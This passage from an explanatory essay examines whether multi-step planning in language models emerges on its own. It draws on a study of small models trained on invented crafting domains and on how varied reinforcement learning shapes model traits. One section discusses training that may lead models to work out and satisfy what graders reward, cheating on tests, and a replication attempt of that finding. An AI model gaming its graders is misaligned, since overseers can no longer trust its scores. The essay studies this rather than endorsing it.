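*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) is the most direct study of how planning develops across the stages of training. Men, Jin and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. The tasks came from three invented domains, Fantasy Alchemy, Livestock Farming and Electronic Assembly. In each, the model has to make a target item by combining others according to recipes it learned in training, while ignoring items it doesn't need. Short tasks take up to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

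In one alchemy task, the model has to make a "starquench vial" from a stock of nine items. In its written reasoning, it starts from the target, finds that both ingredients are missing, looks up what each requires, and continues until it reaches something it can make immediately. This is backward chaining, and the model learned it by imitating examples the researchers had written.

Imitation alone did not extend short plans into long ones. Models pretrained only on short tasks learned the single steps and solved 90% of new short tasks, but none of the long ones. Adding all the middle-length examples raised the share of long tasks solved at least once in eight attempts to nearly 3%. Adding 5% of the long examples as well raised it to 11%, and Men and colleagues emphasise how few long examples this improvement needed. Reaching 79% took half of the long examples. These results count against the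 idea that planning over many steps appears by itself once a model knows the steps.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to three models whose pretraining had contained different mixtures of good and bad reasoning. The bad kind picked ingredients straight from the stock without thinking about what they would make. Rewards depended only on whether the model produced the target item. For comparison, some models learned from a teacher model that judged every token they wrote, a method called on-policy distillation. The table gives average success over tasks of all three lengths:

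| Pretraining examples | Before | Rewards on short tasks | Rewards on middle tasks | Rewards on long tasks | Teacher on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Good and bad equally | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Twice as many bad as good | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

Rewards did not help when pretraining had already taught good habits. When pretraining had taught an equal mixture of good and bad habits, rewards helped a good deal by favouring the good ones. In the last row, rewards on longer tasks slightly lowered the score. The model had solved no long tasks before this stage, even with eight attempts at each, so training usually had no success to reinforce. The teacher could still help because it scored each token whether or not the attempt succeeded. But the teacher could already plan, so planning learned from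 it is not emergent.

The gains carried over between domains. Men and colleagues gave rewards only for alchemy, yet in the last group, training on short alchemy tasks raised success on short livestock tasks from 41% to 55%. This training could not have taught the model any livestock recipes, so it must have made the model more likely to use its good reasoning habits across domains. This is close to the clear case of emergence described earlier, except that the researchers had put the same habits into the pretraining examples for all three domains.

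The study also shows why pass@*k* is hard to interpret for long plans. A model that takes each step of a 15-step plan correctly 60% of the time will complete the plan about once in 2,000 attempts, and has only a 0.4% chance of completing it at least once in eight attempts. If training raises that 60% to 90%, the model will complete the plan 21% of the time. As with the sudden jumps on arithmetic tests, the scores would suggest a new ability, although the model already took most of the steps correctly. Men and colleagues therefore do not treat their gains on long tasks as evidence that reinforcement learning raised the limit of what the models could do.

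### What varied training favours

Men and colleagues rewarded tasks in a single domain, whereas developers of leading models reward many kinds of task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during such training. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about what will earn a reward, a strategy that can work in any environment.

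Varied training favors general strategies largely because they can earn rewards in more environments. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, spread evenly over ten environments. A strategy that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward there. With 1,000 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000 chances in both cases. In the post's toy model, the general strategy can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough.

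Keeping track of the current state, setting sub-goals and checking results all help in most environments, so varied training should strengthen these habits. It should also strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying that, the trait the post is about. The same training pressure could therefore produce both good planning and cheating on tests. But as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out, training favors a general strategy only if it carries over between environments better than the model can learn tricks specific to each one. If reinforcing a plan for repairing software did not improve how a model plans a delivery, variety would not help.

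These are predictions about broad tendencies, and researchers have only begun to test them on real models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce a result from Apollo Research and OpenAI on models learning to please their graders, but the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. This suggests that the outcome depends on the details of the training, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

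### What laboratories disclose

Outsiders could run that test because Olmo's developers published versions of the model from before and after its reinforcement learning. For the strongest models, outsiders usually have only the finished product and what the developer chooses to disclose. When GPT-5 did much better than older models on planning puzzles, Corrêa and colleagues could attribute the improvement to training on reasoning problems, but could not check which problems were used.

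Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that developers now train agents in about a million environments, and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than pretraining. Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four weeks, with more than 100 million attempts. The second stage therefore used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as the first. In the chess experiments, by contrast, the best share for reinforcement learning was between a fifth and a third of total computing power, though that share rose as the total increased.

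With a million environments, a developer could unintentionally train a model on planning. If one environment in 10,000 involved scheduling deliveries or stacking objects, the model would have practised on a hundred such environments. A high score on a new planning puzzle would still show that the model can plan, but it would be weak evidence about whether the model learned to do so without training on planning tasks.

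Comparing a trained model with its base model may no longer isolate what reinforcement learning adds. Yue and colleagues made this comparison on the assumption that the base model showed what prediction alone had taught. According to Lambert, developers now add worked reasoning to the training text before reinforcement learning begins, and it is unclear whether any base model with minimal ability to reason in writing still exists, even inside the laboratories. A base model trained on worked reasoning may already have imitated the plans of an earlier model that learned them from rewards. DeepSeek did something like this with R1, using a version trained purely by reinforcement learning to supply reasoning habits for the final model.

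A developer could make claims of emergence testable without publishing its training data. It could list the kinds of task it rewarded, state whether they included planning puzzles or simulated businesses, and say at what stage it added worked plans to the training text. Researchers could then test the model on kinds of task that weren't on the list. Without that information, they can measure how well a model such as GPT-6 Astra plans, but they can't tell how much of its planning its developer trained for.
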